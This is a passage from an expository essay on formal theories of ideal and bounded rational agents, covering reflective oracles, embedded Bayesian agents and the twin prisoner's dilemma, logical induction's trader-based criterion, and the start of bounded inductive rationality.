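In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, a win be worth 1, and a loss be worth 0. The matcher shows heads with probability *p* and the evader with probability *r*. For the matcher, heads is worth *r* and tails is worth 1 − *r*, so its program *E* outputs 1 with probability *r*. For the evader, heads is worth 1 − *p* and tails is worth *p*, so its program *E* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *p*.

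If *p* is above 1/2, the evader always shows tails, so *r* = 0. But then the matcher always shows tails too, which makes *p* zero. If *p* is below 1/2, the evader always shows heads, so the matcher does too, and *p* would be 1. Therefore *p* must be 1/2. The evader is then indifferent, and *r* must also be 1/2, since otherwise the matcher would strictly prefer one face. Each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

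Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. Classical game theory gets the same result by listing the players separately from everything else, whereas here an opponent is an ordinary part of the world. Each player knows the correct probabilities for the other's action and still takes part in the game, so Binmore's argument doesn't rule out every ideal for agents that predict each other. But the theory assumes that each agent already knows what would happen under each action, which the agent in the five-and-ten problem didn't.

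### A hypothesis class with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues applied the idea to agents that learn. Their agent considers every environment that a program could generate using a particular reflective oracle. To find a probability, the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions determine the probability to within 1/1024. Because the oracle handles programs that never stop, every program the agent considers defines a proper environment. With one more question, the agent can pick the better of two actions, or pick at random if they are equally good.

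A program with this oracle can therefore do all the agent's calculations, so the class includes worlds that contain the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent keeps its grain of truth even if the world also contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents. The class also includes all computable strategies, so it is far larger than previously known classes.

The oracle is closer to real computers than it may appear. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses at each of its answers that approaches the right value, although the program can't tell us how close a guess is. Reflective oracles also can't decide which programs halt, because their random answers leave out too much information.

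Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent may not explore enough in an unknown environment, so Leike and colleagues also studied Thompson sampling. A Thompson-sampling agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were real for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable multi-agent environment, even if they don't know the game at the start.

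In their 2025 follow-up, Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper had not fully correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and maximise expected reward. They supply the missing proof, showing that players who begin with a suitable mixture of all strategies computable with the oracle eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, without any built-in tendency to explore or randomise. In repeated matching pennies, for example, players who care little about later rounds come to show each face about half the time.

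Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because this class violates his third condition. If all the programs that can consult the oracle are numbered, a contrary strategy can use the oracle in round *t* to find what program *t* would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, and if it is program 50, the contrary strategy never makes the same move in round 50. So no deterministic strategy can match a possible move of the contrary strategy in every round.

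Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result in 2001, based on exact ties. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If each payoff changes by a tiny random amount drawn from a continuous range, such ties almost never occur. The players then almost never randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to use their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. This protects their theorem, but it means that the players randomise because the oracle keeps them indifferent.

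The players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might hold for people who share a culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend when one agent predicts itself.

### Many consistent oracles

The rules for a reflective oracle don't determine all its answers. Let program *A* output 1 if the oracle says that program *B* does so with probability above 1/2, and let *B* do the same with the roles reversed. Let *a* and *b* be their probabilities of outputting 1. If *b* is above 1/2, then *a* = 1, and if *b* is below 1/2, then *a* = 0. The same holds the other way round. Three pairs are consistent:

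| | Probability that *A* outputs 1 | Probability that *B* outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always output 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both randomise | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Nothing in the two programs favours one of these pairs. The choice can also affect how well agents do. Suppose two robots can move heavy furniture only if they work together. If both go to the living room, each collects 10 grams of dust. If both go to the hall, each collects 1 gram, and if they separate, neither collects anything. A robot whose partner goes to the living room with probability *b* expects 10*b* grams there and 1 − *b* grams in the hall, so it is indifferent between the rooms when *b* = 1/11.

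With one oracle, both robots always go to the living room and collect 10 grams. With another, both always go to the hall and collect 1. With a third, each goes to the living room with probability 1/11, and they average about 0.9 grams. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this one, some reflective oracle produces it. Each robot maximises its expected reward in all three cases, so the theory's standard of rational choice doesn't explain why one pair collects about eleven times as much as another.

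Programs that never stop leave even more freedom, since the oracle can assign them any output probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues point out that for any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle makes it computable, although no single oracle does this for all distributions. The choice of oracle therefore matters more than the choice of AIXI's universal machine, which cannot make an uncomputable sequence computable. All reflective oracles agree, however, about distributions that an ordinary program can calculate to any desired accuracy. It is not known whether they agree about anything else, and there is no accepted reason to prefer one oracle over another.

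### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent in its own hypothesis class can also learn about itself. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will maximise expected reward at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions from experience and compares expected rewards only to choose its current action.

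For example, suppose the vacuum robot could move a chair, which takes time worth 2 grams of dust, and collect 10 grams from under it in the next cycle. AIXI assumes it will collect the dust, so it values the plan at 10 − 2 = 8 grams. Suppose also that another program usually takes control after the robot moves a chair, and the robot has then collected the dust only one time in ten. Self-AIXI could learn this and would value the plan at 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 gram.

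Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI, but they didn't construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. Wyeth and colleagues, and separately *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, showed that reflective oracles make it possible to construct such a class. The convergence argument also needs a technical condition that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has established for any pair of classes.

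Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the environment. If it finds out that it tends to cooperate, it doesn't change its estimate of whether another robot running the same program will cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents have hypotheses about universes, where a universe is a single rule that gives the probability of the agent's next action as well as its next percept. Let *h* be the history and *w*(λ | *h*) the current weight of universe λ. After action *a*, the new weight and the prediction for percept *e* are

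$$w(\lambda \mid h,a) = \frac{w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'} w(\lambda' \mid h)\,\lambda'(a \mid h)} \qquad\qquad \rho(e \mid h,a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h,a)\,\lambda(e \mid h,a)$$

After the agent acts, universes that predicted the action gain weight before the percept arrives. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under ρ, its overall prediction. The framework's term for this is an embedded best response. Joint AIXI plans in the same way, but none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it.

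The framework also describes a less demanding agent that plans *k* steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour beyond that. As the agent learns to predict that it will plan *k* steps ahead, it effectively plans 2*k* steps ahead, and then further still. Under additional assumptions, it converges to full planning.

The agent's predictions of its future actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities if two conditions hold. The first, a "grain of uncertainty", is that the agent's overall prediction gives every possible history a positive probability, so that it never divides by zero. The second, the grain of truth, is that the agent gives every history at least *C* times its true probability, for some fixed positive number *C*.

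But the true universe depends partly on the agent. Changing the agent's prior may change its policy, and so change the universe it has to predict. The agent's hypothesis class must therefore contain universes with agents that use the same class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* obtains such a class by extending the work on reflective oracles. It also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and proves that it exists. This is a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

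The theorem guarantees convergence only on histories that actually occur. If a robot always turns right, the grain of uncertainty ensures that its prediction for a left turn is defined, but not that it is sensible. In a small hypothesis class, the only hypothesis that allows a left turn might be one in which everything is random. A class of all computable universes includes better alternatives, such as a universe with the same room and a slightly different robot, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that these correctly predict what would happen if the robot turned left.

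### Structural similarity and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Two agents are structurally similar if information about one agent's policy is also information about the other's. This can happen because they share an origin, as with two copies of one AI model or animals with shared genes, or because they found similar solutions to the same problem.

The preference for simple universes makes such similarities more probable. Suppose the robot's program takes 1,000 bits to write down and the rest of the universe takes 500. A universe with two copies of the robot takes about 1,500 bits, because the program is written only once. A universe with a different 1,000-bit program in the second robot takes about 2,500. There are about 2<sup>1000</sup> such programs, so these universes have a total weight of about 2<sup>1000</sup> × 2<sup>−2500</sup> = 2<sup>−1500</sup>, roughly the same as the single universe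 with two copies. If the agent treated the two programs as independent, it would assign a probability of only about 2<sup>−1000</sup> to the second being a copy of the first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

This information matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose the payoffs to the agent are:

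| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But an exact copy makes the same choice, so either both cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 1. An evidential agent that knows this will cooperate.

The agent might be unsure how similar the other player is. Suppose the other makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*, and otherwise cooperates half the time. The expected payoffs are

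$$\text{cooperate: } 3q + \tfrac{1}{2}(3+0)(1-q) = 1.5 + 1.5q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } q + \tfrac{1}{2}(5+1)(1-q) = 3 - 2q$$

Cooperating is better when 3.5*q* is greater than 1.5, or when *q* is greater than 3/7 (about 43 per cent). At *q* = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At *q* = 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

A causal agent defects at every value of *q*, since its choice doesn't affect what the other player does. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *c*, it expects 3*c* from cooperating and 5*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c* from defecting, which is always more. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues reason causally, so two of them would defect even if they ran identical programs. A reflective oracle therefore doesn't settle the choice between the two kinds of reasoning.

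### Subjective and objective equilibria

Two evidential agents that cooperate are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either could get 5 by defecting while the other still cooperated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces two alternatives. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given the agent's beliefs about the universe, including how its behaviour relates to that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given the similarities that actually exist between the agents. Agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and under additional conditions they converge towards embedded equilibria.

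The two can differ because an agent may never test its beliefs about the actions it doesn't take. Suppose another robot always cooperates. The agent cares only about the current round and gives probability 0.6 to "it makes the same choice as I do" and 0.4 to "it always cooperates". Cooperating is worth 3 under both hypotheses. Defecting appears to be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, so the agent cooperates. The other robot cooperates too, as both hypotheses predicted. If the hypotheses also predict the agent's own actions equally well, their probabilities never change. The agent keeps getting 3 each round when it could get 5, even though it predicts every percept correctly and gave the true hypothesis a prior probability of 0.4.

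So the choice of prior still matters, as it does for AIXI. The prior also determines how similar the agent initially expects others to be, and therefore whether *q* starts above 3/7. A preference for simple universes might not settle this, because one universal machine could need many more bits than another for the instruction "use the same program again".

The framework uses evidential rather than causal reasoning for two reasons. Evidential reasoning makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits today's large AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions. Both are good reasons to study evidential agents, but neither shows that an ideal agent would be one. Causal reasoners would reply that the twin prisoner's dilemma rewards a kind of reasoning that does worse in other problems. An evidential homeowner, for example, pays 1,000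 dollars to the predictor who writes about termites, though the payment removes no termites. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, but the framework leaves it out because it is hard to formalise for a series of decisions.

### How these agents answer the four questions

An AIXI-style agent with a reflective oracle must maximize expected reward, averaged over all environments that programs with that oracle can generate. The embedded Bayes-optimal agent must instead respond optimally to its predictions about universes, counting its own action as evidence. Both conditions are as exact as AIXI's once the oracle or inductor and the prior are fixed.

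An agent can meet these conditions inside the kind of world the theory describes, which is the main advance over AIXI. But such a world has to run programs with a reflective oracle, or something equivalent, and no known physical device can do that. With a limit-computable oracle, an ordinary computer can approach the ideal, but it cannot compute how close it is. These results show that an ideal agent can be part of what it reasons about, but they don't resolve the objection that a real agent is much smaller than its world.

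These theories require more choices than AIXI does. Besides a prior, someone must choose an oracle, which also fixes one of several equilibria, and must choose between evidential and causal reasoning. In the furniture example, the choice of oracle determines whether the result is 10 grams or 1, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the decision rule determines whether it is 3 or 1. So there are currently many exact ideals for agents like Emmy, and different actions are optimal under different ideals, though a realist can regard these choices as details that a better theory will settle.

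These theories still divide history into actions and percepts, and someone has to specify which events in the world are the agent's actions. Hypotheses about whole universes partly remove the boundary between agent and environment, because they explain both actions and percepts and let each be evidence about the other. But when the agent compares policies, it keeps its predictions about percepts fixed and varies only what it does. A universe can include a power failure after certain histories, but the agent still cannot choose to compute the same action in a way that produces less heat.

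## Logical induction: a precise standard for reasoners with limited computation

Agents with a reflective oracle can be part of the worlds they consider, but only if those worlds contain the oracle, which nobody can build. Logical induction instead concerns an ordinary computer that never finishes its reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states an exact condition for such a computer's beliefs and describes a program that meets it.

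### Why probability theory needs a reasoner that has finished thinking

Suppose the vacuum robot's computer has not had time to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π. A probability of one in ten that it is a 7 seems sensible, but it violates the laws of probability. Under those laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the robot has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the probability has to be 0.

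A standard argument for these laws is that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them. But if the digit is a 3, a bookmaker who has calculated it can sell the robot a ten-cent bet on 7 that is certain to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the laws until somebody has proved the implication in question, but this would let the robot give 7 a probability of nine in ten as well as one in ten.

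A computer can't avoid the problem by working out the finished probabilities in advance. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for all the sentences of a language that can express arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must get probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula can do. It follows that no program can compute them either. If only provable sentences must get probability 1, some of the probabilities become definable, but they are still not computable. A computer can at best produce provisional probabilities and keep revising them.

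### Beliefs as prices

In logical induction, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 each day for every sentence of a formal language. A "day" is one step of the process and may take as long as necessary. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.7 expresses 70 per cent confidence that the sentence is true. A separate deductive process releases proven sentences. By day *n* it might have released every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

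The prices have to withstand traders, which are programs that buy and sell shares. Suppose a share in a sentence costs $0.70 and a share in its negation costs $0.50. A trader that sells one of each receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.20, whatever the sentence is about. One such profit does not disqualify the reasoner, but if the prices never change, the trader can repeat the sale every day and earn an unlimited amount without risk.

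To define this in general, let a world be an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything proven so far true. Write *T<sub>i</sub>*(φ) for the number of shares in φ that the trader buys on day *i* (negative if it sells), *P<sub>i</sub>*(φ) for the price, and *W*(φ) for 1 or 0 according to whether φ is true in world *W*. The trader's worth on day *n*, judged by *W*, is

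$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\bigr)$$

The trader exploits the prices if this quantity is bounded below but not above over all days and all worlds plausible on those days. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

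A trader can gain even if no share it holds ever pays out. Suppose it buys ten shares in φ at 0.20 and ten in ψ at 0.30, for 5 dollars in all, and the deductive process then proves "φ or ψ". Together the shares are now worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, even if the process never proves either one by itself.

The digits of π show how a price can be reasonable before the answer is known. Suppose traders bet on one digit each day, the digits are so far out that no efficient trader can predict them, and a tenth of them are 7s. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed near 0.20, a trader could sell one share each time. Ten sales would bring in 2 dollars and pay out about 1. The trader would limit its risk by waiting for old bets to be settled before making new ones. If the price stayed near 0.05, it could buy instead. It has nothing to gain only if the price stays near 0.10.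 Once the deductive process reaches a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to 0 or 1.

### A program that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three parts. The first part sets each day's prices for a market with a single trader. It has to take the trader's orders into account, but those orders depend on the same day's prices. To make this possible, a trader's orders must by definition change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.

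Suppose the trader buys 0.6 − *p* shares at price *p*, and sells if this number is negative. At a price of 0.6 it does nothing, so the program sets the price there. If a trader buys at any price, the program sets the price at 1, where a share can't earn a profit. In general, the program looks for prices *V* that stay the same when it adds the trader's order to each one and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

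$$V(\varphi)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi)+T_V(\varphi))\bigr)$$

Here *T<sub>V</sub>*(φ) is the trader's order for φ when the prices are *V*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At these prices the trader buys only what costs 1 and sells only what costs 0, so it can't gain in any world. The exact prices may be impossible to write down, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than 1 dollar.

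The second part of the program limits losses. Given a budget of *b* dollars, it shrinks a trader's orders so that the trader's worth never falls below −*b* in any plausible world. If a trader with a budget of $5 has already lost $4 in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $3 there, the program cuts the order to a third. New proofs influence prices through these budgets. Until a sentence is proved, the budget limits how much of it a trader can buy, because the sentence is false in some plausible worlds. A proof rules out those worlds, so the trader can keep buying and push the price towards 1.

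The third part combines all the efficient traders into one. It lists every pair of a Turing machine and a polynomial, and on day *n* runs each machine for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. Every efficient trader is somewhere on this list. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*, once with each whole-dollar budget *b*, and the program multiplies its orders by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup> before adding them to the rest. The combined trader can therefore never lose more than

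$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

No efficient trader can exploit the prices. If some trader on the list did, a version of it with a large enough budget would too. That version's gains, multiplied by a fixed weight, would still have no upper limit, and the others could lose at most 2 dollars in total, so the combined trader would also exploit the prices. This can't happen, because the first part of the program chooses prices at which the combined trader gains less than 1 dollar altogether.

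### What a logical inductor learns

If the axioms are consistent, several theorems follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor, not just this program. One is that the price of each sentence converges. If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy below 0.4 and sell above 0.6, earning more than 0.20 each time.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Every theorem gets a price of 1 and every refutable sentence gets 0. Sentences that the axioms can't settle get something in between, and simple ones can't get too close to 0 or 1. If κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, then an unrefutable φ has a limiting price of at least *C* · 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>, for some fixed positive *C*. This resembles the weighting in AIXI's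 prior. If the language contains symbols that the axioms never mention, an inductor's limiting prices can also serve as predictions of a stream of data. They then give every string of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's universal prior gives it.

Getting theorems right in the limit is easy, however. A program can price everything at 0 and change a price to 1 whenever a proof turns up. Garrabrant and colleagues put more weight on inductors recognising patterns before the proofs arrive. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on be theorems that some program can write out in polynomial time. Then

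$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to 1 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

however long the proofs are. For example, suppose the robot's computer has a program that simulates where the dust will settle. Run *n* takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and always ends with most of the dust in corner A, B or C, although the axioms can't prove this for all runs at once. Writing the sentence "run *n* ends in A, B or C" takes almost no time, and running the simulation would prove it. So for large enough *n*, an inductor prices this sentence near 1 by day *n*, long before run *n* could finish. The prices of the three separate outcomes also come to add up to about 1, even while the inductor has no idea which corner it will be. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas to start trusting the next ones.

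This works without any trader having a complete model of anything. In Solomonoff's theory, each hypothesis has to predict all the data, but a trader can correct a single mistake, such as probabilities for a sentence and its negation that add up to 1.2, and ignore the rest of the market. This matters because an embedded agent is smaller than its world. At least for beliefs about logic, exact guarantees are possible without a grain of truth, though they cover only patterns that an efficient program can pick out.

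Calibration needs more conditions. Suppose the axioms can settle every sentence in an efficiently writable series. If the proportion of true sentences among those the inductor prices near 0.8 converges, it converges to about 0.8. But it may not converge. For example, suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π decides whether each whole block is true or false. A sensible reasoner prices each sentence at 0.5 in advance. Yet each new block makes up about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so the proportion of true ones keeps swinging between roughly 90 and 10 per cent. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that this proportion keeps returning close to the price. If the inductor has time to find out whether earlier sentences were true before it prices the next one, a stronger theorem guarantees that its average error shrinks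 to zero.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

If the axioms can describe computations, some sentences are about the inductor's own prices, and it learns to price these correctly too. For example, if the price of φ<sub>*n*</sub> on day *n* is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, the price of the sentence stating this approaches 1 as *n* grows.

This makes a paradox possible. Let χ<sub>*n*</sub> be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 0.80". If the price is 0.50, the sentence is true and therefore underpriced, but if the price is 0.90, it is false and overpriced. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 0.80. The traders can't react sharply to tiny differences in price, and the price gets so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. A reflective oracle handles a similar paradox by answering at random. Logical induction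 is deterministic, but the last decimal places of the price are unpredictable enough to take the place of randomness.

Inductors also come to trust their later prices. Today's price for a sentence approaches the average of the prices the inductor expects to give it on some later day. If it thinks its later price will be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, its price today should be 0.5. Roughly speaking, it also satisfies

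$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr)\ \gtrsim\ p$$

so that if it supposes it will later be at least 95 per cent sure of something, it becomes about that sure now. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above *p*" with a gradual one, because blind trust would be a mistake about sentences like χ<sub>*n*</sub>. If the later price of χ<sub>*n*</sub> is exactly 0.80 or more, the sentence is false, and the inductor ought to know this in advance. As with the other theorems, the result concerns long series of sentences and later days that a program can calculate reasonably fast.

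These results matter for an agent that has to reason about a more capable version of itself. By Gödel's theorem, an inductor's axioms can't prove their own consistency, but the inductor can still learn from experience that they are reliable. For any computable function *f*, however fast-growing, its confidence on day *n* that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than *f*(*n*) symbols approaches certainty as *n* grows. It never becomes certain that no contradiction exists. Its trust in its later self also extends only to beliefs, so these results don't show whether a faster robot would still want to remove dust.

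### What the criterion leaves open

One of the theorems shows a serious weakness in the criterion. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are replaced on any finite number of days, so it could price every sentence at 0 for the first billion days. The criterion therefore does not forbid any particular price on any particular day, and an engineer cannot use it to tell whether tonight's price is reliable. The theorems guarantee that a series of prices eventually stays within, say, 0.01 of the right values, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds on how long this takes are uncomputable.

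Their program is also far too slow to use. With only 100 sentences and eleven possible prices for each (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), it would have about 10<sup>104</sup> lists of prices to search. It also uses far more computation than any of the traders that must not be able to exploit it, so "limited computation" describes the traders better than the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could restrict the traders further, for instance to *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and get a faster inductor that learns less. They don't intend the program for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, which is also useless as software but inspired practical methods that combine the predictions of many simple models.

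There are also many different inductors. The order in which the program lists the traders affects its prices, and two inductors can settle on different probabilities for a sentence that the axioms leave open. Having many inductors might be tolerable if the criterion identified the best one, but it doesn't rank them.

Some reasonable requirements also conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, and their inductors have the first 12. One they lack comes from Haim Gaifman, who wanted a reasoner to approach certainty that a general law holds as it sees more and more instances and no exceptions. No reasoner can have this property along with computable prices that become coherent in the limit. A realist who hoped for a single perfect reasoner has to give up Gaifman's property, computability, or coherence in the limit.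 Giving up computability would be natural for an ideal like AIXI, but then no agent made of ordinary parts could attain the ideal.

Finally, a logical inductor doesn't act or choose which questions to think about. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to a shortcoming of agents that cooperate only if they find a particular proof within a fixed budget. Such an agent can't distinguish a claim that is very probably true from one that is very unlikely, since it has a proof of neither. The inductor's probabilities would distinguish them, but the agent would still need a rule for turning them into choices.

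The obvious rule is to choose the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it, but this brings back the problem of the 5-dollar and 10-dollar bills. Once the inductor has learned that the agent will take the 5, any probability conditional on taking the 10 is one tiny probability divided by another, and none of the theorems ensures that the result is sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ensured good answers to questions about impossible suppositions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid some of this difficulty by applying a similar test directly to an agent's choices.

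### A limit, or a way of improving

Ngo classed logical induction with AIXI as work on the limit of perfect rationality. Demski could see why, but thought the theory's main contribution was to make rationality more bounded. He described rationality in logical induction as "directly about how you improve", rather than an ideal that a reasoner approaches. He contrasted logical induction with AIXItl, which he thought merely forces an uncomputable idea into a computable form. Making logical induction computable required solving new problems, such as how to assign a probability to a sentence before anyone has proved it.

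A later result supports Demski. Suppose a reasoner published an inductor's limiting prices from the first day. These prices are perfectly coherent, but an efficient trader can exploit them. Roughly, the trader takes a series of symbols that the axioms never mention, each of which may be true or false. It assigns them values one at a time, always choosing the value that the prices make less probable, so the price of the whole combination at least halves with each step. Buying one share in each successive combination costs at most 1 dollar in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on). Yet there is a plausible world in which all the shares pay, so the trader's possible worth has no upper limit. (A full proof has to make the trader's choices continuous.) Unlike the reasoner with fixed prices, an inductor whose prices still move can raise them in response to these trades.

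So the supposed state of perfect rationality does not meet the criterion that leads reasoners towards it. One reader found this troubling for the criterion. Another found it puzzling but far from damning, and had worked on a weaker criterion that fixed prices can meet.

Ngo's classification is still partly right, because the theorems all concern the limit as the number of days grows without bound. They establish nothing definite about a reasoner that stops after a thousand days. Demski himself said that logical induction needs massive computing power because it comes from starting with idealised rationality and trying to "drag it down to Earth".

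Ngo's objection that the starting point may be incoherent does not seem to apply here. Coherent probabilities for all sentences exist, and a computable process converges to them while recognising patterns and describing itself accurately. This removes one reason for scepticism, that an exact standard must either assume unlimited computation or fail when a reasoner thinks about itself. It gives less support to realism in Ngo's sense, which concerns perfect rationality. Someone could accept every theorem about logical inductors and still believe that some ways of revising beliefs are better than others but no reasoner is perfect.

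### Logical induction and the four questions

The exact condition is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. Many sequences of prices meet this condition and none counts as the best, so it is a criterion of rationality rather than optimality.

An ordinary computer can run a program that meets the condition, and the program has beliefs about its own prices. AIXI and the agents with reflective oracles each lack at least one of these properties. But the program needs more time and memory every day, forever, which no computer in a finite space could provide. An outside observer also couldn't check whether a reasoner meets the condition, because any finite record of its prices is compatible with either meeting or failing it.

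The theory leaves more unspecified than AIXI does. Someone has to choose the axioms, the deductive process, the class of traders and the order in which to list them. Even after these choices, the criterion does not determine the prices on any given day without a particular program, and it never determines which action to take.

Logical induction treats beliefs about the reasoner the same way as beliefs about the rest of the world. Traders bet on a sentence about the inductor's own program as they would on any other sentence. But the theory assumes that the deductive process supplies proofs from outside, without errors, whatever the prices are, and that the computer keeps running the same program. An inductor in the corner of the room could have well-founded beliefs about what its program will output tomorrow, but the theorems don't cover the case where dust stops the computer's fan and the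 program fails to run.

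## Bounded inductive rationality: a precise standard for choosing

Suppose the vacuum robot can take either 60 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of π is a 1. A logical inductor could put the chance of a 1 at about 1/2, but it has no rule for choosing. Standard decision theory has a rule, but to follow it the robot would have to calculate the digit, which is probably beyond any computer. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that a computer with limited time can follow and under which the robot should take the 60 cents.

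Letting the inductor's prices guide the choice brings back the problem of the 5-dollar and 10-dollar bills. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that the agent can keep taking the 5 even if it faces the same choice every day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the 10 would pay less than 5. The bet is void if the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent follows the prices and takes the 5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day.

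### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by never asking what reward an untaken option would have given. In each round, the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The reward may depend on a calculation the agent can't finish, or on someone's prediction of its choice. The agent also announces an estimate *e<sub>t</sub>* of the reward it will get in round *t*.

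A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward *h<sub>t</sub>*. The hypothesis class might contain every program that runs within a certain time. No hypothesis has to describe the whole world, so the theory doesn't need to assume a grain of truth. A hypothesis can promise 0 in most rounds and promise more only on the rare problems it is good at.

The criterion has two parts. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

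$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\ \le\ 0$$

It must also cover every hypothesis in the class. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. If it does so infinitely often, there must be a set *M* of test rounds, in which the agent took the recommended option, such that

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)\ \to\ -\infty$$

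as *T* runs through the rounds of rejection. So the agent may go on ignoring a generous promise only if the hypothesis keeps falling short when tested.

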